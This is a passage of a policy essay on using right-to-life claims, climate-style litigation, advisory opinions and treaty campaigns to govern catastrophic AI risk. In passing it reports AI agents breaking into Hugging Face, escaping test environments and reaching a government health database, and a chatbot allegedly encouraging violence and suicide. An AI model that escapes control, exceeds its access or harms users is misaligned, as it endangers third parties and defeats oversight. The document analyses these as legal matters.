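This is much closer to what Türk asked for, because it names the developers and provides for someone to receive the reports. The word "consider" weakens it, but diplomats use the word because it makes a recommendation easier to accept. The other government can support the recommendation, hold a meeting and truthfully report five years later that it considered the idea. The recommending state can drop the word to get a clearer commitment, but refusal is then more likely.

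The Human Rights Committee, reviewing the United States, could write:

> The State party should require developers of advanced AI systems to report promptly any incident that reveals a reasonably foreseeable threat to life, and should ensure that a public authority can investigate.

This is the strongest of the three, since it rests on a treaty that the United States has ratified and no government had to approve it. But it replaces "serious incidents" with "threat to life", because the Committee needs a link to a right in the ICCPR. A developer could decide that a break-in at a software company threatened nobody's life and not report it. The Council's version has a similar gap, unless the agents exposed somebody's personal data. Under either version, the Hugging Face breach might have gone unreported, although regulators would want to study such a near miss. An advocate should therefore ask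 for a definition that covers any escape from a test environment, whether or not it harmed anyone, and explain that reports of such escapes would alert a regulator to a threat to life in time.

Incident reporting can also become law without any of these bodies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to a European regulator without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. European legislators put this requirement in a product safety law more than two years before Türk's letter.

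## Making the claim in court, as climate campaigners did

A court can order a government to act, which the UN human rights bodies cannot do. Climate campaigners have used courts this way for more than a decade, and Druzin and colleagues take their litigation as a model for AI. Climate claims based on the right to life have succeeded in some national courts, most famously in the Netherlands, but no international body has yet found that a government's climate policy violated that right. Several claimants who invoked the right to life won on a different right.

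### How climate change became a human rights claim

The idea of treating climate change as a human rights issue is usually traced to a meeting of small island states in the Maldives. The *Male' Declaration on the Human Dimension of Global Climate Change*, adopted on 14 November 2007, states that climate change has "clear and immediate implications" for human rights and lists the right to life first among them. The states asked the UN human rights office for a study and the Human Rights Council for a debate.

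The Council agreed four and a half months later. On 28 March 2008 it adopted *Resolution 7/23. Human rights and climate change* without a vote, on a proposal from the Maldives that had 69 co-sponsors, according to IISD's *Human Rights Council Adopts Resolution on Climate Change* (2008). The Maldivian foreign minister, Abdulla Shahid, said that "the right to life itself" was at stake for his country, the Mail & Guardian reported. The resolution does not mention the right to life, but it does mention the right to development, which matters to governments that want their economies to keep growing.

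The study, *The relationship between climate change and human rights* (2009), followed nine and a half months after the resolution. The UN human rights office accepted that heatwaves, floods, storms and hunger threaten lives, but doubted whether the effects of climate change were human rights violations in a strict legal sense. Its reasons were that nobody could trace a particular harm to a particular country's emissions, that global warming was usually only one of several causes, and that many of the effects were projections, whereas lawyers normally establish a violation after the harm has occurred.

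Someone bringing a claim over AI would do better than climate claimants on the first two points. Greenhouse gases from many sources mix in the atmosphere, but investigators could trace the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to one company's agents. The AI claimant would do worse on the third point, since nearly all the deaths people fear are still in the future.

The Council recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment almost thirteen years later, on 8 October 2021, by 43 votes to 0, with China, India, Japan and Russia abstaining. The General Assembly did the same on 28 July 2022, by 161 votes to 0 with 8 abstentions. Neither resolution is binding. The whole process took fourteen years and eight months. At that pace, a campaign on AI that began with a declaration in 2027 would obtain a General Assembly resolution in about 2042.

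The Maldives also had an advantage that AI campaigners lack. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had just called warming "unequivocal", and, as OHCHR noted, member states had approved the panel's summaries. Governments that were later sued had therefore already accepted the science. They have not approved any comparable assessment of the danger of losing control of AI.

### What the courts and committees decided

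| Decision | Right to life | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda*, Dutch Supreme Court, December 2019 | Succeeded, together with the right to private and family life | The state had to cut emissions by 25 per cent |
| *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, Human Rights Committee, published January 2020 | Accepted in principle, failed on the facts | Climate change could make a future deportation unlawful |
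| *Sacchi v. Argentina and others*, Committee on the Rights of the Child, 2021 | Not decided | States can owe duties to children abroad, but these children should have gone to national courts first |
| *Billy v. Australia*, Human Rights Committee, 2022 | Failed | Australia violated the rights to home and family life and to minority culture |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, European Court of Human Rights, April 2024 | Left open | Switzerland violated the rights to private and family life and of access to a court |
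| *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others*, same court, same day | Not decided | Inadmissible |
| Advisory opinion, Inter-American Court of Human Rights, published July 2025 | Treated as threatened by climate change | People have a right to a healthy climate |
| Advisory opinion, International Court of Justice, July 2025 | Treated as threatened by climate change | States must prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating companies |

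### The Dutch order

Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Dutch state in 2013 together with nearly 900 citizens. It wanted the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. A district court ordered this in 2015 under ordinary Dutch negligence law. The appeal court upheld the order in 2018 but based it on the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Supreme Court agreed in December 2019.

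The Supreme Court held that "immediate" in the phrase "real and immediate risk", from *Osman*, means that a danger directly threatens the people concerned, not that it will arrive soon. The state also did not need to know who would die, because the duty could protect the whole population. Both points would help a claimant in an AI case.

The Dutch government argued that the country's emissions were too small to matter. The judges answered that every country must do its part, because each reduction limits warming a little. This reasoning applies poorly to AI. If the Netherlands banned dangerous models, the rest of the world would be about as exposed as before, because the companies building them are elsewhere. But the reasoning would be stronger in the United States than it was for climate change, because a handful of companies do most of the frontier work there and one government could supervise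 all of them.

The hardest part of *Urgenda* to repeat for AI is its numerical target. Judges are wary of making policy, and these judges could say that they had not made any. The IPCC had reported that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020, and governments had endorsed that range at successive climate conferences. The Court ordered a cut of 25 per cent, the bottom of the range, and left the choice of measures to the politicians.

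Nobody has agreed a number like that for AI. The nearest substitute may be the commitments that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below them. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a judge would be enforcing standards that the developers wrote and could change.

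In a later Dutch case, a district court ordered the oil company Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030. The appeal court cancelled the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty of care towards the public, and it used human rights to interpret that duty, but it could not find a scientific consensus on the percentage cut that applied to one company. The case suggests that a court might find that an AI developer owes a duty of care and still rule in its favour.

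The Netherlands narrowly met the *Urgenda* target, with some help from the pandemic and a mild winter. The government had also closed a coal plant early and, mainly because of nitrogen pollution, lowered the motorway speed limit. The ruling's effect is hard to separate from other causes, but it gave ministers a deadline they could not postpone.

### Sea walls instead of emission cuts

Ioane Teitiota came from Tarawa, a crowded atoll in Kiribati where seawater was getting into the wells and people fought over the remaining land. New Zealand refused him protection and deported him in 2015. He complained to the Human Rights Committee that the deportation had put his life at risk.

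The Committee accepted that climate change could one day make it unlawful to send people back to a country like Kiribati, and that living conditions there might become incompatible with the right to life well before the island was under water. But it found that New Zealand's courts had assessed his situation reasonably. It reasoned that Kiribati might become uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years, and that in that time its government, with foreign help, could still protect or relocate people. Two members dissented.

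That reasoning should worry anyone bringing a claim over AI risk. A government can nearly always say that there is still time for somebody to act, and with AI it can add that researchers may find a way to make the systems safe. The claimant would have to show that it will be too late to act by the time the harm appears. Many people who fear a loss of control over AI believe this, but it is one of the most disputed parts of their case.

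The complaint in *Billy* was more successful, but on different grounds. Eight Torres Strait Islanders, complaining for themselves and six of their children, told the Committee that the sea was flooding their villages and damaging family graves, and that Australia had neither built adequate sea walls nor done enough about its emissions. A majority rejected the right-to-life claim, again pointing to the ten to fifteen years available for action, though several members dissented. But the Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home and family life and to their culture. It asked Australia to compensate and consult the islanders and to continue working to keep the communities safe on their islands.

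The islanders therefore won on adaptation (protection against the effects of climate change) but got much less on its cause. The same could easily happen with AI. A committee could tell a government to defend its hospitals against cyberattacks or store more vaccines, without asking it to do anything about AI developers. Those measures would be useful, but they would not help much if people lost control of a very capable system.

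It is also unclear which other right someone bringing a claim over AI could rely on instead, though privacy is the most likely. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other American nonprofits allege that an AI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database. Patients whose records it reached would be identifiable people with a present injury, and Australia allows individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee. If they won, the remedy would probably be better data security.

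### Who can sue, and whom

The European Court of Human Rights decided its two main climate cases on 9 April 2024, and they went in opposite directions.

KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, had evidence that heatwaves kill women of their age at a higher rate. The Court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by missing its own 2020 emissions target and never working out how much carbon it could still emit. It said that it did not need to decide whether the right to life also applied, and that the principles were largely the same for both rights.

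Four women had also applied as individuals, but the Court rejected their applications. An individual had to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. The judges made this test very hard to meet so that not just anyone could sue. They allowed the association to sue because otherwise hardly anyone could. But they based that exception on the special features of climate change, so a group worried about AI would have to persuade the Court to extend it.

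In *Duarte Agostinho*, six young Portuguese people complained against Portugal and 32 other countries. They argued that emissions from all those countries were heating Portugal. The Court held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them, and that they should have gone to the Portuguese courts first. It feared that if a country had obligations to everyone its emissions affected, those obligations would have almost no limit.

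The Committee on the Rights of the Child had taken a more generous view in *Sacchi*. Sixteen children, among them Greta Thunberg, complained against Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The Committee held that a child abroad is within a country's jurisdiction if the country controls the source of the emissions and the harm is a foreseeable result of its conduct. It also accepted, provisionally, that the children were victims, since some had asthma that wildfire smoke made worse. But it rejected the complaint because the children had not first gone to the national courts.

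Someone in Kenya who feared a model built in London would lose under the European Court's approach but might get a hearing under the Committee's. However, the Committee can hear complaints only against countries that have accepted its complaints procedure. China and the United Kingdom have not, and the United States has not even ratified the children's convention. France has accepted the procedure and is home to Mistral, but few people expect Mistral to be the first company to lose control of a superhuman system.

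A claimant inside the United Kingdom could complain about Google DeepMind's models in British courts, which apply the European Convention. Jurisdiction would be less of a problem, but the claimant would still have to qualify as a victim. Standing is easier to establish in the Netherlands, where foundations can sue in the public interest. The country has no leading frontier developer, but it has ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. A Dutch foundation might ask a court to order the government to consider AI safety when it licenses exports. The case would be bold, and the link between those licences and anyone's death would be remote.

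The requirement to try national courts first also causes delay. The Swiss women first wrote to their government in November 2016 and won in Strasbourg more than seven years later. *Urgenda* took six years. After the Strasbourg ruling, Switzerland's parliament declared in June 2024 that the country had already done enough, but the committee of governments that supervises the Court's judgments has kept asking questions.

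### Future generations before the judges

Courts have discussed future generations but have been reluctant to accept them as claimants. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights said that later generations would carry a growing burden, but that the Convention's obligations are to people alive now. The Dutch Supreme Court did not need to rely on future claimants, since people already living in the Netherlands were at risk.

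Germany's Constitutional Court got around the problem in March 2021 by holding that the country's climate law violated the freedom of young people already living, because it let their elders use up most of the remaining carbon budget and would force drastic restrictions on them after 2030. The argument is clever, but it depends on a carbon budget, and a year of careless AI development does not use up a measurable share of anything comparable.

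Colombia's Supreme Court went further in 2018, when it ordered the government to draw up an "intergenerational pact" to protect the Amazon. Even in that case, the claimants were living people, a group of 25 children and young adults.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has come closest to addressing the concern about extinction. In July 2025 it published an opinion on climate change that Chile and Colombia had requested in January 2023. A divided court held that international law absolutely prohibits conduct that could irreversibly damage the natural balance on which life depends. The prohibitions on genocide and slavery are also absolute. The majority reasoned that other rights mean little if people lose the conditions they need to survive.

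An advocate could similarly argue that if losing control of AI would end every right at once, international law should prohibit conduct that risks it. But the Court was writing about ecosystems, it was split, and the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. The opinion also doesn't specify how likely irreversible damage has to be before the prohibition applies, which is the main question about AI.

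### What AI claimants have and lack

Climate claimants could point to harm that scientists had measured, including deaths in heatwaves. AI claimants can point to the computer break-ins and to deaths that families link to chatbots. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a suit by a father who says that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. None of this measures catastrophic risk. A chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that escapes its developer's servers are different failures, and a judge could order a remedy for the first that has no effect on the second.

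Claimants can likewise identify the victims of only some harms, such as the hacked organisations and the bereaved families. The victims of a pandemic or a loss of control over AI would be more or less everyone, and courts tend to tell claimants in such cases to go to parliament instead.

AI claimants can cite scientists' warnings, but they have no government-approved scientific consensus and no treaty targets. The lack of targets may be the easiest gap to close, because governments can agree on a target without settling how likely a catastrophe is. If they agreed on even one measurable commitment, a court would have something to enforce. For example, they could bar companies from releasing a model that has broken out of a secure test environment until outside experts have examined it.

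### An advisory opinion on AI

An advisory opinion avoids several of these hurdles, though it is not binding. There is no defendant, and the claimants do not have to be victims or go through national courts.

The General Assembly and the Security Council can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on any legal question. Requests usually cite Article 96 of the UN Charter and Article 65 of the Court's Statute, as did the December 2024 request announced in *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion* (2024). The United States has a veto in the Security Council but not in the Assembly. Specialised UN agencies can ask only about their own work, so in 1996 the Court refused to answer a question on nuclear weapons from the World Health Organization. Campaign groups cannot ask for an opinion themselves and need a government to sponsor the request.

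For climate change that government was Vanuatu, which took up an idea that law students in the Pacific had begun promoting in 2019. The Assembly made the request by consensus in March 2023, and the Court answered unanimously in July 2025. United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* lists the request beside the Assembly's earlier ones on Israel's wall and on Kosovo, and describes it as an effort to deal with a systemic global challenge, a description that would also fit a request on AI.

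No government seems to have proposed one. If one did, the wording would matter a great deal. The Court answers legal questions, so asking whether AI might cause human extinction would invite it to decline or to say something vague. A more useful question might be:

> What obligations do states have under international law, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to prevent AI systems developed on their territory from causing large-scale loss of life in other states?

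The Court could answer this without predicting anything. It could say whether a host government must supervise frontier developers, whether it owes that duty to people abroad, and whether the precautionary principle applies outside environmental law. On climate change, it found that a state can break international law by failing to regulate private companies, and it cited fossil fuel licences and subsidies as possible breaches. A similar finding about AI would make it much harder for a government to treat its developers' safety practices as a purely domestic matter.

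The International Court of Justice could not settle how dangerous AI is. Before its climate hearings, the Court met IPCC scientists and relied on reports that governments had already approved. In an AI case, it would receive conflicting submissions from states, and the judges would probably fall back on general language about due diligence. They might also reject the wider use of precaution. A sponsor should probably wait until it has some agreed evidence to put before the Court.

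Even a good opinion needs governments to follow it up. The General Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution on the climate opinion in May 2026. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) quotes one delegate who called the Court's approach an overreach into state sovereignty and defended each country's right to run its own energy policy. Governments could easily raise the same objection about AI policy. The sponsors of the draft resolution, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), included the Netherlands, South Korea and Singapore, which all have a stake in the chip industry. An advocate looking for a sponsor could start with them.

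The Inter-American Court would be quicker to approach, since any member of the Organization of American States can request an opinion there. It has already been willing to reason boldly, but it is also the court the United States can most easily ignore.

### The November 2026 suit

On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. No court had ruled on any part of the suit by the next day.

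The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs object to five practices: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the health or comfort of a community.

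Much of the complaint's opening quotes the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's recent statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This statement may be the most useful because companies have a legal duty not to mislead investors, so Anthropic cannot easily dismiss it as a careless remark.

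The plaintiffs write about the possible death of every human being, but they did not plead the right to life because American law gives them little choice. When the United States ratified the ICCPR, the Senate declared that its main articles were not self-executing, so individuals cannot base a lawsuit directly on them. The US Constitution protects people mainly against the government and does not generally require it to protect them from private parties. The closest American equivalent of *Urgenda* was *Juliana v. United States*, in which young people argued that federal energy policy violated their constitutional rights. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2020 because it thought judges had no power to order the sweeping plan the young people wanted.

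Consumer law also lets the plaintiffs sue the developers directly. A human rights claim has to go through a government, and this government has so far left the companies to regulate themselves.

A third reason is standing, the American requirement that a plaintiff have a personal stake in the case. In an earlier suit, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted proper safety measures. Hunt pleaded public nuisance, defective products and a doctrine that obliges the state to protect natural resources. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case in September 2025, in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), because most of the harms in the complaint were things that "could" or "may" happen, Hunt was no more exposed to them than anyone else in Hawaii, and an order against OpenAI would have left its competitors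 free to carry on. The judge quoted a colleague who had told plaintiffs in a similar case that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Hunt filed an amended complaint the next month, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025).

The November plaintiffs seem to have learned from this. They sued in a state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. They named five developers, which partly answers the point about competitors. They describe break-ins that have already happened as well as possible future disasters. They say they were injured because they had to take staff and money away from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury from a doctors' association in 2023, though the argument sounds weak.

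The plaintiffs are still asking for an enormous order, one that stops the development of frontier AI. California judges can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would draw them into complex economic policy, as this one obviously could. If the plaintiffs win anything, it will probably be narrower, perhaps an order about systems that hack third parties. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) put bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline and left extinction out.

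State governments have sued under similar laws. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is suing OpenAI for deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and accuses Altman of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". In September 2026 Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Afterwards OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The pause came in the same autumn as several other alarms, so the suit may not have caused it. Still, a right-to-life campaign would hope for this kind of conduct, and Florida was seeking it under a consumer law. Eight more states sued in October, seeking among other things to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure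 that they are aligned with human values.

Litigation can also discourage developers from slowing down. In September 2026 subscribers brought an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, as reported in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A developer that will slow down only if its rivals do may now be sued either for continuing or for agreeing with them to slow down.

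### Looking for a right-to-life case about AI

No court appears to have decided a claim that catastrophic AI risk violates the right to life, and it is unclear whether anyone has filed one. The families suing over chatbots plead wrongful death, a claim for compensation under American law that does not require a treaty.

India's Supreme Court has been reluctant to take on AI, although Indian law might seem to favour such a claim. The constitution protects life and personal liberty, people can petition the Court directly on behalf of others, and in 2024 the Court recognised a right to be free from the adverse effects of climate change. In August 2026 it heard a petition for binding rules on the government's own use of AI, and sent the petitioner back to the authorities. "We are not experts," the judges said, according to the Press Trust of India's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions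 on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026). On 30 November it refused another petition, on manipulation by algorithms. The judges thought the subject very important but a matter for government policy, as Roy reported in *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation*.

Neither petition was about catastrophic risk, and the petitioners in both asked for a great deal. The August petitioner wanted an expert committee, audits of existing government systems and new legislation. Judges would have less reason to send a petition back to ministers if it was based on one death or one break-in and sought only an independent investigation.

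## Building a treaty without the leading powers, as with nuclear weapons

Willing states could write some of the rules that judges would need in an AI case, without waiting for the United States and China. Campaigners took this approach with nuclear weapons, the closest earlier case of a technology controlled by a few powerful states that could kill millions of people. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning the weapons, though none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

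Lawyers had tried the right to life first, and it got them surprisingly little.

### The right to life and the bomb

The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 14* (1984) ranked nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life which confront mankind today". It called on all states, including those outside the ICCPR, to prohibit the production, testing, possession, deployment and use of these weapons and to recognise all of these as crimes against humanity.

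The comment suits an argument about AI in two ways. The Committee objected to designing and possessing nuclear weapons, not only to using them. It also warned that "human or mechanical error or failure" could set them off, which is close to what people fear about advanced AI.

The nuclear-armed states kept building weapons regardless, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. It then shrank because Washington and Moscow negotiated cuts and the Cold War ended. Sanders-Zakre reports in *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* that when the Committee returned to the subject in General Comment 36, several nuclear-armed states argued that weapons of mass destruction were outside the ICCPR's scope.

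In December 1994, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In *Legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons* (1996), the Court accepted that the right to life continues to apply in wartime. But it held that the laws of war determine whether a killing in battle is arbitrary, so the right to life added nothing further to the analysis. A claim about an AI developer would mostly avoid this problem, because the laws of war would not govern a company's loss of control of a model in peacetime.

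The judges also wrote that the environment represents the living space and health of human beings, "including generations unborn", and that radiation could damage food supplies and cause genetic defects in people born later. They treated this risk to future generations as a fact about the weapons to bear in mind when applying the law, but did not say that future people had rights.

The Court split seven to seven on the main question, and its president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie with his casting vote. The Court held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether they would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges were less evenly divided than the tied vote makes them look, since three of the seven who voted no thought the weapons were unlawful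 without exception.

The gap over state survival matters to anyone seeking a similar opinion on AI, because a government racing to build advanced AI could claim that its survival depends on getting there first.

The judges did agree unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, tried to enforce that duty against all nine nuclear-armed states. Six of them had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the Court dismissed the cases against the other three, Britain, India and Pakistan, holding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

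### From deterrence to human consequences

Governments with nuclear weapons defend them by appealing to deterrence, the idea that nobody will attack a country that can destroy the attacker. Countries without the weapons have little to contribute to that debate, because they have no arsenals, war plans or secret intelligence. Campaigners instead asked what a nuclear explosion would do to people and who would look after the survivors, questions that a health ministry in any country could discuss.

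In April 2010, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), spoke to diplomats about nuclear weapons in humanitarian terms. A month later, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including five nuclear-armed states, expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of these weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then each hosted a conference on those consequences.

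| Step | Date | Participation or vote | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo conference | March 2013 | 127 states | India and Pakistan attended |
| Nayarit conference | February 2014 | 146 states | India and Pakistan attended |
| Vienna conference | December 2014 | 158 states | Britain, India, Pakistan and the United States attended |
| Humanitarian Pledge | From December 2014 | 127 states endorsed it | None endorsed it |
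| General Assembly decision to negotiate | December 2016 | 113 for, 35 against, 13 abstentions | Most opposed it or abstained |
| Adoption of the treaty | July 2017 | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstention | None took part |
| Entry into force | January 2021 | 50 ratifications required | None had joined |
| First review conference | November to December 2026 | 75 parties and 26 further signatories | None attended |

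In Oslo, relief agencies and governments discussed how they would respond to a nuclear explosion, and the Norwegian chair concluded that nobody could adequately help the victims. Participants discussed wider effects on climate, food and the economy in Nayarit, then accidents and the law in Vienna. The reasoning that AI campaigners most need is in the summary by the Austrian chair, who accepted that the probability of a nuclear explosion may be low but concluded that the risk is still unacceptable because the consequences would be catastrophic.

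Austria ended the Vienna conference with a pledge to help "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Other governments joined the pledge, which became the Humanitarian Pledge.

The supporters then moved to the General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations. The established disarmament bodies work by consensus, so one nuclear-armed state can stop a negotiation before it starts. The United States urged its NATO allies to vote against the talks and to stay away if they went ahead. Nearly all of them stayed away, including Norway, which had hosted the first conference under a previous government. The Netherlands attended after pressure from its parliament and cast the only vote against the treaty, while Singapore abstained.

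allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report, gives the current membership and quotes the president of the General Assembly, who called it a majority of the world's countries. It is a majority without much military power. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that the states under American nuclear protection (NATO members, South Korea, Australia and Japan) also missed the review conference.

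### Which language did the work

Humanitarian language describes what happens to people, as when a doctor explains that one bomb over a city would destroy the hospitals and leave burns patients with nobody to treat them. People use human rights language to make a claim against a government, as when a family that fell ill after a nuclear test demands that the government responsible pay for their treatment.

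Arguments about humanitarian consequences contributed more to the nuclear ban than the right-to-life claim did, though the evidence for this is suggestive at best. The right-to-life claim had been made since 1984 without leading to a treaty. A treaty was adopted seven years after Kellenberger's speech, following conferences on blast, burns, fallout and famine. But many governments were also frustrated by slow progress under the NPT, and campaigners had learned from the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The treaty also depended on majority voting, because the same arguments would have failed under a consensus rule that gave every state a veto.

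Humanitarian language probably worked partly because it does not involve accusing anyone. The United States and Britain could attend the Vienna conference without having to defend themselves, as they would have had to at a hearing on whether they were violating the right to life.

Human rights language had a smaller role. LCNP's *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons* (2021), by American lawyers, describes the treaty as "suffused with a humanitarian perspective" but adds that it protects victims' rights and cites human rights law. The clearest example is Article 6, which requires members to assist people on their territory who have been harmed by nuclear testing or use. In early December 2026 the review conference agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims but postponed a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain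 outside* (2026).

Doctors still advocate for the ban on nuclear weapons. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, spoke at the conference for IPPNW (2026), an international physicians' movement, and began by describing what medicine does when there is no cure. Karina Lester, an Aboriginal Australian, told Democracy Now! that British nuclear tests in 1953 had blinded her father.

An AI campaign could borrow this method by inviting hospital managers to explain how long their generators last after a cyberattack, or epidemiologists to estimate how quickly an engineered virus would spread. These experts could speak about plausible harms in their own fields, but for loss of control, the programme would have to rely on test results, near misses and forecasts. The ICRC would also be a less natural ally, because its work centres on armed conflict.

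### What the ban has changed

The treaty binds its members, but nearly all of them had already agreed under the NPT not to have nuclear weapons. It therefore mainly added duties such as not helping others with banned activities, not hosting other countries' weapons and not threatening to use nuclear weapons.

Supporters expect the larger effect to come from stigma. They hope that nuclear arsenals will come to look disgraceful, as chemical weapons do, even to governments that reject the treaty. Members are trying to build that stigma, and they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" in their final declaration, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Supporters also point out that the United States lobbied its allies against the treaty in 2016, which they think it would have been unlikely to do if it considered the treaty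 meaningless.

The effect on investors is easier to measure. The Dutch peace organisation PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons track which banks, insurers and pension funds finance companies that make nuclear weapons. They found 306 such institutions in their 2022 report and 260 in their 2025 report. Six months after the treaty was adopted, ABP, the Dutch pension fund for public employees, announced that it would stop investing in nuclear weapons makers.

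However, the count doesn't show that the treaty was responsible. Norway's state fund had been excluding such companies for more than a decade before the treaty existed, and some investors may have left for purely commercial reasons. The 2025 report also showed a rise in the value of the remaining institutions' holdings, so the companies were not short of money.

The critics' evidence is simpler. No nuclear-armed state has cut its arsenal because of the ban, and no study seems to have found that it affected any arsenal. The president of the General Assembly told the review conference that more than 12,000 warheads remained and that the total would probably grow, allAfrica reported. There were roughly 15,000 in 2017, but the drop is mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. Their last arms control treaty expired in February 2026.

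The 1997 ban on landmines is the best evidence that a treaty can influence states outside it. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower found that the ban had changed the conduct of countries that never joined. The United States, for instance, stayed out but used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991. Yet even this norm has weakened, as the United States gave such mines to Ukraine in 2024 and five European countries bordering Russia announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty.

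Landmines were also relatively easy to give up, because most armies could manage without them. Governments consider nuclear weapons essential to their survival, and several now talk about advanced AI the same way. An AI treaty is therefore likely to face resistance closer to what the nuclear ban faced.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, have used human rights arguments more directly. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council to call for national moratoria on them. A year later, Human Rights Watch argued that these weapons would threaten the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity.

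Governments took the issue of autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. After years of little progress, campaigners and supportive governments also took it to the General Assembly in 2023, where a resolution won 164 votes in committee. The November 2025 committee vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The campaign's headline figure for the next resolution, in October 2026, was 163 states (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

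These texts do refer to the human rights work. In its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly took note of a 2022 Human Rights Council resolution and of the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty. But it left the drafting to the talks in Geneva, where any member can block an agreement.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons looked promising for a while. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a text by consensus (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate from the group's work (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Midway through the Convention's review conference in November, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

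*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations for the whole week of talks, so delegates had to meet informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats. At 4:30 on the last morning, negotiators announced a compromise that gives them two years to propose rules, which could be binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026).

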